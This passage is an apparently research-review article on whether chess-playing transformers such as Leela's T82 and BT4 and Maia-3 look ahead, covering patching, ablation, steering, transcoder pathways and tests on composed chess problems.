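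But the correct move ranks first after layer 13 in only 76.7% of the puzzles that Leela solves. Across the two sets, the last layer therefore corrects more puzzles (about 5,500) than it spoils (about 3,800).

### What the value head finds

Leela's value head seems more accurate than its policy on forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value head rates the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move Leela plays. However, this comparison uses new forward passes from positions one move later, where there is less left to calculate.

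The value head also misses the win at the puzzle position itself. In forgotten puzzles, it gives a win a mean probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved ones, and rates a loss as more likely than a win.

The two heads are in fact fairly consistent. If the value head predicts the results of playing by the policy, the value of a position *s* should satisfy

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the policy's probability for move *m* and $V(s_m)$ is the value of the resulting position for the same player. In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a winning probability of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head outputs directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which still has an average policy probability of 16.9%.

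This makes me hesitant to say Leela has solved these puzzles internally, since a network that had found a forced mate might be expected to rate the position as won. But both heads take the same final vectors as input, so whatever demotes the move in the last layers may also keep the value head from rating the position as won. Applying the value head at intermediate layers would help settle this.

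### Repeating the look-ahead tests

The correct move could rank first at an intermediate layer because of luck or a general preference for captures. To see whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles. They also ran the tests on solved puzzles and found the same patterns as Jenner and colleagues, who had used a retrained copy of T82. This extends the original findings to the unmodified network.

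The patching test needed different corrupted positions because the correct move already has a low probability in a forgotten puzzle. The researchers required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1, rather than its probability to fall below 10%. They also excluded puzzles in which the relevant squares overlap, leaving 5,597.

Swapping activations at the target squares of the 3rd and later moves again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The effect faded after layer 11, as the 1st move's target square became more important. An earlier version of the paper describes the interventions' effects as somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.

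The researchers count look-ahead as present if a swap at the 3rd move's target square does more damage than 95% of swaps at random squares. 85.9% of the puzzles meet this criterion, compared with the 5% expected by chance. As in the earlier ablations, though, a random square is an easy baseline to beat.

Zeroing attention head L12H12's weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the example with the queen capture, the correct move's final probability falls from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing this weight has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

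A new version of the test asks whether the link is what puts the correct move on top in the first place. The researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the correct move leads after layer 13. They then cut various weights and read the policy at that layer again:

| Weights set to zero | Correct move loses the top place | Its log-odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
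| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Only the most-attended other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The most-attended other weight in each of these heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

This is better evidence than a fall in log-odds alone because it shows that the choice of move at layer 13 sometimes depends on the link. It also adds a fairer control, which cuts one other weight instead of 4,095. The controls change the top move as often as they do because the lead is often narrow. The correct move has a median probability of 39% at this layer.

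In most of the 2,068 puzzles, the correct move stays on top after both links are cut. Sandmann and colleagues treat their percentages as lower limits because information about the 3rd move can take other routes. That's reasonable, but the direct evidence still covers only a minority of forgotten puzzles. Across all 3,781 puzzles where the correct move leads after layer 13, whether or not they show look-ahead, cutting both links removes that move from the top in 32.2%. This is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the whole forgotten set.

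The researchers also tested the other heads Cruz had identified. L12H17 and L13H3 behave much like L12H12 in forgotten puzzles, while cutting the same link in L11H10 or L11H13 has no visible effect.

Probes find the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Part of the gap may come from training on fewer puzzles, about 6,000 forgotten ones compared with 16,500 solved ones. Probes on a random network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the 3rd moves there may be harder to predict. As before, the probe receives the target square of the correct 1st move, which is a bigger hint in forgotten puzzles because Leela plays a different move.

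The patching and ablation results show that look-ahead can run and favour the correct move, yet something else in the network overrides it. Tests on solved puzzles couldn't show this. A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined Leela's play would predict the wrong moves in these positions.

### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues think Leela ends up rejecting the correct move because it has learned to prefer safe moves, and this preference grows stronger in the late layers. Such a preference would make sense in training because most moves that give up a piece are bad, so a network that can't reliably calculate the follow-up would usually do well to reject them.

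To measure the preference, the researchers borrowed the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety and threats. For a concept *c* and a move *m* from position *s* to position $s_m$, they calculated the change $\Delta c_m=c(s_m)-c(s)$ and averaged it over the policy at layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

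Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a sacrifice that lowers the king-safety score by 20 and 40% to a quiet move that raises it by 10. The layer's concept preference for king safety is then 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8. If a later layer reverses the two probabilities, the preference rises to −2, so the policy has shifted towards safety.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put less weight on such moves and more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Absolute values are hard to compare between concepts because many concepts are zero in many positions, but the trends across layers are still informative.

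The trends don't establish that the preference for safe moves causes the mistakes. Leela's play also improves sharply over the same layers, and stronger players probably do more to meet their opponents' threats, so the shift towards safe moves could be part of playing better chess. The researchers therefore tried to change the preference and see how that affected Leela's answers to the puzzles.

### Steering Leela towards risk

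The intervention adds the same vector to the residual stream at all 64 squares:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

Here *v* is a direction of length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the vectors at that layer, and $\alpha$ is now the steering strength. To find *v*, the researchers calculated how small changes to the vectors would alter the full network's preference for a concept. They then averaged the results over all squares and 10,000 ordinary positions, using no puzzles at this stage.

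They tested the steering on the same general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that they had used to measure T82's strength. To avoid fitting the steering strength to the test puzzles, they chose it on a random half of the set and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this 200 times.

Reducing the weight on meeting the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the best result, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers also tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way, and these did much worse. This control matters because the best strength, −0.5, shifts every vector by half its typical length.

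With this setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, or about 1.5% of its earlier successes. The researchers also tested the setting on the separate forgotten dataset, after removing 53 puzzles that were also in the general set. Leela solved 71.7% of the remaining puzzles. This figure can't include any new failures, because Leela gets every puzzle in that dataset wrong without steering.

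### Puzzles that no layer had solved

With steering, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had never solved at any layer. The second result suggests that steering does more than stop the late layers from discarding a solution, because no layer had found one in those puzzles.

The published figures imply that the general set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solved. Steering therefore led Leela to solve about 280 of the forgotten puzzles and 240 of the others, so nearly half of the improvement came from puzzles that Leela had not forgotten.

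One possible explanation is that the safety preference affects more puzzles than the term "forgotten" suggests. Look-ahead may support a sacrifice that never becomes any layer's top move because the preference already suppresses it. Steering would then let the network choose that move too.

Another possible explanation is that steering just makes Leela more aggressive. Aggressive moves are often right in puzzles, so this would raise the solve rate even where Leela had calculated nothing. The small number of regressions is some evidence against pure recklessness, but positions in which a tempting sacrifice fails would test this better than puzzles do. The researchers also don't report the steered network's playing strength, so it's unclear how the change would affect whole games.

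Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the safety concepts work only because they mark captures, checks and similar moves. Across 31 Stockfish concepts, those that distinguish these moves more clearly also tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts do better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation among the other concepts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, is only slightly above the prediction. The type of move therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

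Steering in an early layer also supports the proposed cause. Increasing the emphasis on the opponent's exposed king at layer 2 gives a solve rate of 92.1%, although it loses 186 previously solved puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the correct move's probability stays close to what it is without steering through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appears only in the last layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakens the final demotion of the correct move, at least in forgotten puzzles.

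I think there is good evidence that a preference for safer moves contributes to many of these failures. It is less certain that this preference overrides a completed calculation. Steering Leela while cutting the L12H12 link would help test this. If the recovered solutions depend on look-ahead, many of them should disappear again.

### The training target

Errors in the training target do not explain why Leela gets these puzzles wrong. Leela learns its policy from search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran a search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings of the original training games. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

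The original targets came from searches guided by an earlier model, so the check isn't an exact reconstruction. But the margin is so large that a slightly different network probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

The policy after layer 13 is closer to the target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of solved ones, measured by the same cross-entropy that Leela minimises in training. The last layer therefore makes the policy worse in most forgotten puzzles, while improving it in most solved ones.

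The researchers think these exact positions probably never occurred in training. If so, Leela learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it doesn't work. Training would have corrected the mistake if it had included enough positions of this kind.

### The full engine and other networks

The full engine can recover from the network's mistake because its search evaluates the position after the correct move, where the win is usually clearer. The researchers gave the engine different limits on the number of positions it could examine, and compared its normal policy with the policy read after layer 13:

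| Limit on positions | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

In these experiments, a puzzle counted as solved if the engine found the first move. A search of 800 positions fixes nearly all of these failures, so someone playing against the engine at normal settings would rarely notice them. The last layer mainly increases the number of positions the engine must search to find the solution. On the puzzles Leela already solves, the layer 13 policy does worse at first but solves 98.6% with a limit of eight positions.

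Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to four other Leela networks to see whether the failures occurred only in T82. These networks come from several generations of training and have 10 or 15 layers and vectors of 256 to 768 numbers. Each of the four solves some puzzles at an intermediate layer but gets them wrong in its final output.

The researchers ran the look-ahead and steering experiments only on T82, so the causes may differ in the other networks. All of these networks rescale the residual stream after each addition, and no Leela network with the more common arrangement exists for comparison. Mistakes on short tactics also occur elsewhere, and researchers have found that a newer chess network missed a mate in one.

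## Evidence from other chess transformers

Nearly all the evidence described so far comes from T82, so it could reflect the quirks of a single network. Studies of other networks only partly address this concern, because each group used different methods and asked a slightly different question. One of these networks is BT4, the newer network that missed a mate in one, which Lin and colleagues analyzed in April 2026.

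The networks also vary in how closely they resemble T82:

| Network | Design | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| T82 | 15 layers, 24 heads each, one vector per square | Visit counts from a search |
| BT4 | 15 layers, 32 heads each, one vector per square | Visit counts from a search |
| Maia-3, medium version | 8 layers, 16 heads each, one vector per square | Moves by human players of a given rating |
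| An image generator adapted to chess | 32 layers, four vectors per square | Puzzle solutions, drawn on a picture of the board |

BT4 is a larger Leela network than T82, with the same kind of policy head and the same smolgen component. Agreement between the two would show that the findings are not an accident of one training run, but it would be weak evidence about chess transformers in general. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected BT5, an even newer Leela network, to a language model but did not test it for look-ahead.

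### Replacing layers with readable features

Lin and colleagues wanted to trace a decision through the whole network instead of testing one square or one head at a time. This is hard because a single number inside a network rarely has a meaning of its own. BT4 keeps 1,024 numbers for each square but has to represent far more than 1,024 facts, so each number helps represent many of them. Three chess players rated how consistently individual units in the feed-forward layers responded to the same thing, and the average rating was 2.05 out of 5.

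The researchers therefore trained a more readable stand-in, called a transcoder, for each feed-forward step. It takes the vector *x* that enters the step at a given square and calculates

$$z=\text{Top-30}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_D\,z+b_D$$

The first formula produces 16,384 numbers, called features, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up 30 learned output vectors, weighted by those 30 numbers. Training adjusts the matrices until $\hat y$ is close to the real feed-forward step's output. Since only 30 features can be active on a square at once, they tend to specialise.

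Attention gets a similar treatment. A sparse attention module replaces a layer's 32 heads with 16,384 much smaller ones, again with 30 active per square. An ordinary head sends a whole vector from one square to another, but each of these sends a single number:

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from square *i* to square *j*, and $v_j$ is the scalar value at square *j*. The individual terms of the sum show which squares the information came from, for instance that a feature is active on h7 because of something on d3.

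To name a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule and checked how often the rule held. The rules fit simple features well, such as one in the first layer that is active only on the opponent's knights. The fit was weaker for tactical features. The researchers interpreted one late feature as marking squares where the player's queen or rook gives checkmate, but only 64.5% of its sampled activations met the weaker rule that the piece gives check there. The three players rated the transcoder features 4.15 out of 5 for consistency and the attention features 3.73.

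*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) had already used a related method to look for planning in Leela networks. Lin and colleagues went further by covering attention as well as the feed-forward steps, so they could also follow information between squares.

The stand-ins are imperfect. They explain at least 60% of the variance in each layer's output, and the attention modules do worst in the middle layers. In T82, those are the layers where the third move's target square begins to matter, so the method may be weakest where look-ahead is most likely to be.

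### How to build a pathway

A pathway is a graph of the features that influence one candidate move. The researchers build it as follows:

1. Run BT4 on the position and list the active features.
2. Switch off one feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, let BT4's own later layers finish the run, and record how much the move's probability changes. Repeat this for every active feature.
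3. Keep the 200 features with the largest effects.
4. For each pair of these, switch off the one in the earlier layer and see how much the later one's activation changes. Draw an arrow between them if it changes by more than 10%.

The effects occur in BT4 itself, since the stand-ins only supply the directions to subtract. But switching off one feature at a time can miss information that several features carry, just as patching one square can miss information that another square duplicates.

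### A mate in one that BT4 underrates

In the main example, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White has mate in one by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The bishop protects the queen there, and Black's knight blocks the rook from recapturing.

BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It gives the most, 35.8%, to taking the knight on g7 with the pawn, and 26.1% to taking on d7 with the queen. Such mistakes are rare, as BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. The example can't test look-ahead, because the game ends with the first move. It is more useful for checking whether the method finds the facts that a chess player would mention.

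BT4 does detect the bishop, through three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 that are active on h7 and draw on d3. When Lin and colleagues cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%, a log-odds reduction of about 0.28. That is a small drop, given that the whole move depends on the bishop. They explain that several layers carry nearly the same signal, and the three features do have very similar output vectors. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered the probability to 0.7%, but this adds the opposite signal as well as removing the original one, so it exaggerates how much BT4 normally relies on these features.

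The rook test is more convincing. One attention feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It is active on g7, where the rook's path ends, but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, and the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 also became inactive. This is better evidence than damaging the network would give, because adding a false fact produced the change a chess player would expect. The probing work on T82 had no experiment of this kind. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 would have been a good control. The false fact also concerns the present board, so the result shows only that such edits can work, not that BT4 represents future moves.

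The strangest part of the example is White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from g2 | Own-pawn feature on g2 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 overestimates the strength of its defences. The pawn protects the queen on h3, so BT4 does not treat the position as urgent and leans towards a conservative move. Without the pawn, the queen looks exposed and BT4 favours moving it.

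The paper's follow-up tests support this explanation only weakly. Suppressing the feature that tracks whether the queen is protected in an exchange raises the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and marking g7 as vulnerable to an enemy rook lowers that of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. The change to be explained is more than 60 points. About half of the mate's gain in log-odds comes from the collapse of the other two moves, and part of that may be sound judgement, since removing the pawn does leave the queen unprotected. The move that BT4 preferred is also a capture with check, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was playing safe.

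The mistake may still resemble the forgotten puzzles, where T82's late layers demote a winning move. But Lin and colleagues don't show that the mate ranked first at any earlier layer of BT4. Miłosz and colleagues, who also studied BT4, point out that the demotion result comes from a smaller network. In 71% of the puzzles BT4 fails, Miłosz and colleagues found that the solution is its second choice, as the mate is here. Late demotion could explain this, but BT4 could also have narrowly preferred another move throughout.

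### Look-ahead in a mate in two

The example that bears directly on look-ahead is in an appendix. It is a mate in two with the same sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as the knight puzzle. BT4 plays the sacrifice, and Lin and colleagues describe these elements of its pathway:

- Features on g6 register that Black's h7 pawn covers the square, so Black can take the knight.
- A cluster of rook-attack features is active on h4, which the researchers read as the coming checkmate.
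- Attention features carry this information from h4 to g6. The one they name is in layer 14, the last layer.

This is the same route that L12H12 provides in T82, from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. The agreement is meaningful because the method did not assume a link between those squares. Features were included in the pathway because switching them off changed the probability of the knight move. The transfer may happen later than in T82, though. After the attention step of layer 14, only one feed-forward step remains before the policy head.

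The pathway also includes a feature related to the opponent's reply, which patching in T82 mostly failed to detect. But the pawn already covers g6 before the knight arrives, so this feature describes the current position and doesn't necessarily represent the capture.

A similar doubt applies to h4. BT4 has a feature in layer 8 for squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with up to two pieces in the way. The feature fits that rule 98.3% of the time. If the features on h4 are like this, they mark h4 as a square that a rook could reach and from which it would attack the king if the file opened. A network could use that information to work out the line, or the information could be one part of a multi-move pattern. Lin and colleagues don't mention any feature for the h7 pawn having left the file, which is what makes the rook's move mate. They also don't report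 how much the knight move loses when the h4 features are switched off together.

In a similar defensive example, the opponent threatens mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to a square from which it can guard h7. A feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a square the knight could defend, and one in layer 14 carries this information back to the square where the knight lands. BT4 therefore seems to link a move to its consequences on another square in defence as well as in attack. However, these cases are hand-picked, and Lin and colleagues don't report the share of positions in which such a transfer occurs.

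### Separate support for each candidate

Lin and colleagues also measured how far the pathways of BT4's top two moves overlap. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either:

| Positions | Overlap | Features in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: the top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
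| Undecided: it leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Features within a pathway also affect each other much more than they affect features in the other pathway. In confident positions, switching off a feature changes later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

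Some of this separation follows from the design of the policy head. It makes the relevant features gather on a move's source and target squares by the last layer, as the researchers confirmed. Features for moves between different squares therefore tend to sit in different places and interact little. The higher overlap for moves that share a source square fits this explanation.

Using probabilities may add to the effect, since whatever raises the top move's probability tends to lower the runner-up's. If the sets contain mainly features that support a move, few features could belong to both sets, especially when the top move has almost all the probability. Measuring the scores before the softmax would avoid this.

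Lin and colleagues call the result parallel reasoning. It is compatible with search, since a search program examines a knight sacrifice and a queen move separately before comparing the results. But BT4 would also show separate support if it only recognised a different multi-move pattern for each move.

To count as search, the network would have to use how the lines turn out. The measurements don't establish this, because they sort features by which first move they influence, not by whether they represent a later move or its outcome. They also don't identify a place where the outcomes of two lines are compared. As in the two-line patching test on T82, the only comparison may be the final softmax. A better test would edit a feature for the outcome of the queen line, such as whether the final check is mate, and see whether BT4 shifts to the knight move after that edit but not after equally large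 edits elsewhere.

### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Maia-3 is a family of networks that Monroe and colleagues trained on human blitz games from Lichess. The networks have the same general design as BT4 but take the players' ratings as an extra input. Each network mixes two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, in proportion to the rating, and attaches the result to every square. It can therefore imitate a beginner or an expert with no change to its weights.

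Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to ask where in the network a move gets its support as the rating rises from 700 to 2500. Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn, recorded how much the move's score changed in either direction, and took the average layer weighted by these changes:

$$\text{centre of mass}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

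Here $m_\ell$ is the total change from the heads in layer $\ell$. Suppose layer 2 contributes 3 units and layer 6 contributes 1, which puts the centre at layer 3. If layer 6's contribution grows to 3 units, the centre moves to layer 4, although layer 2's contribution is unchanged.

Litman began with forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating rose, the centre moved deeper by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It moved deeper at every 100-point step, with roughly half or more of the shift complete by a rating of 1100. The early layers kept working, as in the invented example. One head in layer 2 kept a fairly constant effect, while two deeper heads became four to eight times more important for knight forks.

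The shift isn't specific to good moves or to tactics. Quiet moves deepen too, and so do outright blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as the network becomes less likely to play them. Litman therefore compared each puzzle's solution with the best other move in the same position and reported only the extra shift:

| Type of position | Extra shift, in layers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
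| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |

The longer mates don't shift the most, although they should if the network worked through a line at a fixed number of layers per move and higher ratings let it go further. The result for sacrifices is also surprising, because T82 shows the strongest signs of look-ahead in those positions.

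So, at least in Maia-3, a layer's depth is a poor guide to how many moves ahead it processes. This agrees with T82, where L12H12 can link the target squares of both the 3rd and 5th moves to that of the 1st within the same layer. Litman compares the shift to the way expert human players plan further ahead than weaker ones. The mate results make that comparison doubtful, since nothing here ties deeper layers to later moves.

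The numbers don't rule out a connection either, because they measure only how far the centre moves with skill. A mate in three could depend on deeper layers than a mate in one at every rating, and its centre could still shift by the same amount. Maia-3 may also fail to calculate the longer mates at any rating, since it learned to predict what people play in fast games. Patching the later moves' target squares at different ratings would be a more direct test.

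### Familiar components and a warning

Some parts of Maia-3 resemble parts of T82. One of the two deeper heads for knight forks links squares a knight's move apart, much as T82's piece movement heads do. In a position Litman examined, its strongest links ran from valuable pieces to squares where a knight would fork them. Monroe and colleagues trained transcoders on Maia-3 as well and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved. These results suggest that chess transformers with this design tend to learn similar components, even from human games, but they don't show that Maia-3 combines those components to look ahead.

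Litman's earlier work on the smallest Maia-3 also shows how easily one can misread a component. Switching off a certain head did far more damage to knight forks than switching off any other head in its layer, and Litman took it for a fork detector. The experiments were sound but had tested only knight forks. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) tested other moves and found that the head had almost no effect on pawn forks. It supported knight moves that made real threats and, more strikingly, suppressed aimless ones.

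Researchers identified L12H12's role in puzzles chosen for their difficult follow-ups, so carrying information back from future moves could also be just one use of a more general head. Its effect on those puzzles would remain.

The model least like Leela is an image generator that Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues adapted in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) to mark the best move on a picture of a chess position. They then trained linear probes on its internal vectors to identify the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's next move, neither of which the model had learned to draw.

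Their baselines are stronger than the random network used for T82. One probe received a full description of the board together with the correct 1st move, and another received the vectors of the image generator before it had learned any chess from puzzles. On a measure where a perfect ranking of the squares scores 100, the results were:

| Move to predict | Adapted model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
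| Opponent's reply | 47.8 | 40.9 |
| Player's next move | 47.1 | 41.4 |

The advantage is clear but modest, and the board and the first move are enough to predict most of what the probe can. The comparison suggests that the 15% baseline for T82 was too easy to beat. However, the two scores use different scales, and Razlighi and colleagues did not limit their test to puzzles the model solves. As with T82, the extra information could be general chess knowledge. Razlighi and colleagues did not alter these representations to see whether the model's move changed.

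## Tests of behaviour on unusual positions

Most of the evidence so far comes from looking inside a network. Another way to tell calculation from stored patterns is to test the network on positions unlike those in its training data. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a network that works through moves should still find a checkmate in an unusual one, while one that relies on stored patterns should do worse because it has seen few similar examples.

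The LessWrong author p.b. argued along these lines in a comment thread about the Leela findings, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, saying that a network that has learned only multi-move patterns must see many versions of each pattern to learn when it works. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which tests language models on boards with randomly placed pieces, relies on the same idea that only calculation remains where pattern matching can't help. The study also notes that such boards often lack normal pawn structures and safe places for the king, so they mostly test tactics, not long-term strategy.

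Performance on unusual positions doesn't prove whether a network looks ahead or relies on learned patterns. A network that looks ahead would still need learned judgement to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions, and that judgement can fail on a strange board. A network that relies on patterns could also succeed, because a general pattern, such as one involving a rook, an open file and a trapped king, could fit a board that resembles nothing in the training data.

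### Leela on composed chess problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela on chess problems composed as puzzles rather than taken from real games. Composers usually want the solution to be hard to guess, and their positions often look unlike anything in a normal game.

Leela outputs both a choice of move and a value, which estimates its chance of winning, and the test compares the two. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, the value should also be high. If it chooses the move because of a pattern, the value could be moderate or even low.

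The problems came from the website of the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and most of them were unsuitable:

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| All problems collected | 193,704 |
| Normal rules, and a solution that Stockfish confirms | 54,424 |
| Only one move wins | 1,895 |
| Only one move wins, and it leads to mate in fewer than ten | 1,274 |

White is to move and wins in all 54,424 confirmed problems. But White is often so far ahead that many moves win, and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate. Leela's value output covers only the chances of a win, draw or loss, so it gives the network little basis for preferring a faster mate. (According to Sandmann and colleagues, the engine's search can add a small term that favours shorter wins.) p.b. therefore kept only the problems with a single winning move.

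Leela's top choice was the correct first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, since a chess position typically has about 30 legal moves.

Leela solved deeper mates more often overall, whereas people and search engines find them harder because there is more to calculate. According to p.b., the likely reason is that short problems have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves in which to be clever. The first move of a long problem would then be easier to guess.

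Leela's estimate of its winning chances didn't depend on the length of the mate either. It was around 40% for the mates Leela solved and around 30% for those it didn't. The distributions of estimates for solved and unsolved problems were fairly similar, without the sudden jump in confidence that a person has on finding a forced mate.

White was winning in every problem Leela solved, but the network's average estimate of White's chance of winning fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material. Calculation is useful partly because it lets a player disregard a material deficit when there is a forced mate.

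From these results, p.b. concluded that Leela recognises tactical motifs that might combine into something strong, and often picks the right first move without having found the combination. In the post, p.b. says this rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but acknowledges that the results would also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. According to p.b., proving that look-ahead is absent would require control over the training data or much better tools for examining the network.

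### The exchange about the test's design

Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard, and that Leela might not analyse many of them correctly but might find the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. Jenner's team had used the Little Demon 2 filter to keep such cases out of its own puzzles.

Jenner also made some predictions about p.b.'s problems:

- Patching and ablation would have smaller effects on them than on the Lichess puzzles.
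- Little Demon 2 would give the correct first move a substantial probability.
- Leela would be much less confident in its choices. Jenner called this one cheap, since the team had selected its own puzzles for confidence.
- Leela would often go wrong later in the line, even after finding the first move.

Checking the predictions could show whether the two datasets test the same thing. Jenner offered to do this if p.b. shared the problems, but the exchange contains no results.

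p.b. replied that the original plan had included filtering with a weaker network, but worried critics would object that the test used only puzzles a small transformer is bad at and then showed that a bigger one is bad at them too. That concern is reasonable for a test meant to show a weakness, but it doesn't answer Jenner's point. Without the filter, a correct first move is poor evidence that Leela calculated the mate.

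Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but objected to "ruling out" a larger role on the basis of such specific puzzles. p.b. was arguing against search in the sense of deliberately going through possible outcomes, which Jenner's team had not claimed to find.

They also discussed training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general procedure for looking ahead should carry over to this task better than patterns for beating an opponent. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. The experiment might therefore have provided little evidence about look-ahead, as p.b. had also suspected.

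### What the winning estimates can show

A low winning estimate is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems. Leela's estimate for a position tends to match the average of its estimates after each move, weighted by policy, as it did in the forgotten puzzles. If the policy gives the only winning move 50%, and Leela's estimate of winning is 80% after that move and 0% after any other, the estimate for the position is 0.5 × 80% = 40%, which is the figure p.b. found. Leela could therefore favour the right move because of look-ahead and still give a low estimate of winning.

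Forgotten puzzles are a more direct counterexample. Most of them show signs of look-ahead even though Leela's estimated chance of winning is low. Its value head nearly always prefers the correct move after it is played. So look-ahead can occur without making the value output confident.

The gap between solved and forgotten puzzles is also much larger in the Lichess data. After filters like those Jenner proposed, the average estimate is about 41 points higher for solved puzzles, compared with about 10 points higher in p.b.'s mates. This fits Jenner's explanation that Leela is partly guessing on many of the composed problems. But the Lichess filters also require Leela to be confident of its moves, which would widen the gap whether or not it calculates.

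Even so, a network that had calculated a forced mate to the end should estimate its chance of winning at close to 100%, and Leela usually doesn't. Its estimates average 40% on the mates it solves and 30% on those it doesn't. If the solved mates that it hadn't fully calculated also averaged 30%, and those it had were close to 100%, only about one in seven solved mates would need to be fully calculated to produce the 40% average. This figure is rough, because solved and unsolved problems may differ in other ways, such as material. It suggests that Leela solves these problems by complete calculation at most occasionally.

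The results on depth are harder to interpret because long and short problems differ in how natural their first moves look. A better comparison would match problems on the probability that a weak network assigns to the solution, then test whether Leela's success drops beyond mates in three, which take five moves counting both sides. The internal evidence for look-ahead is good only up to about that distance.

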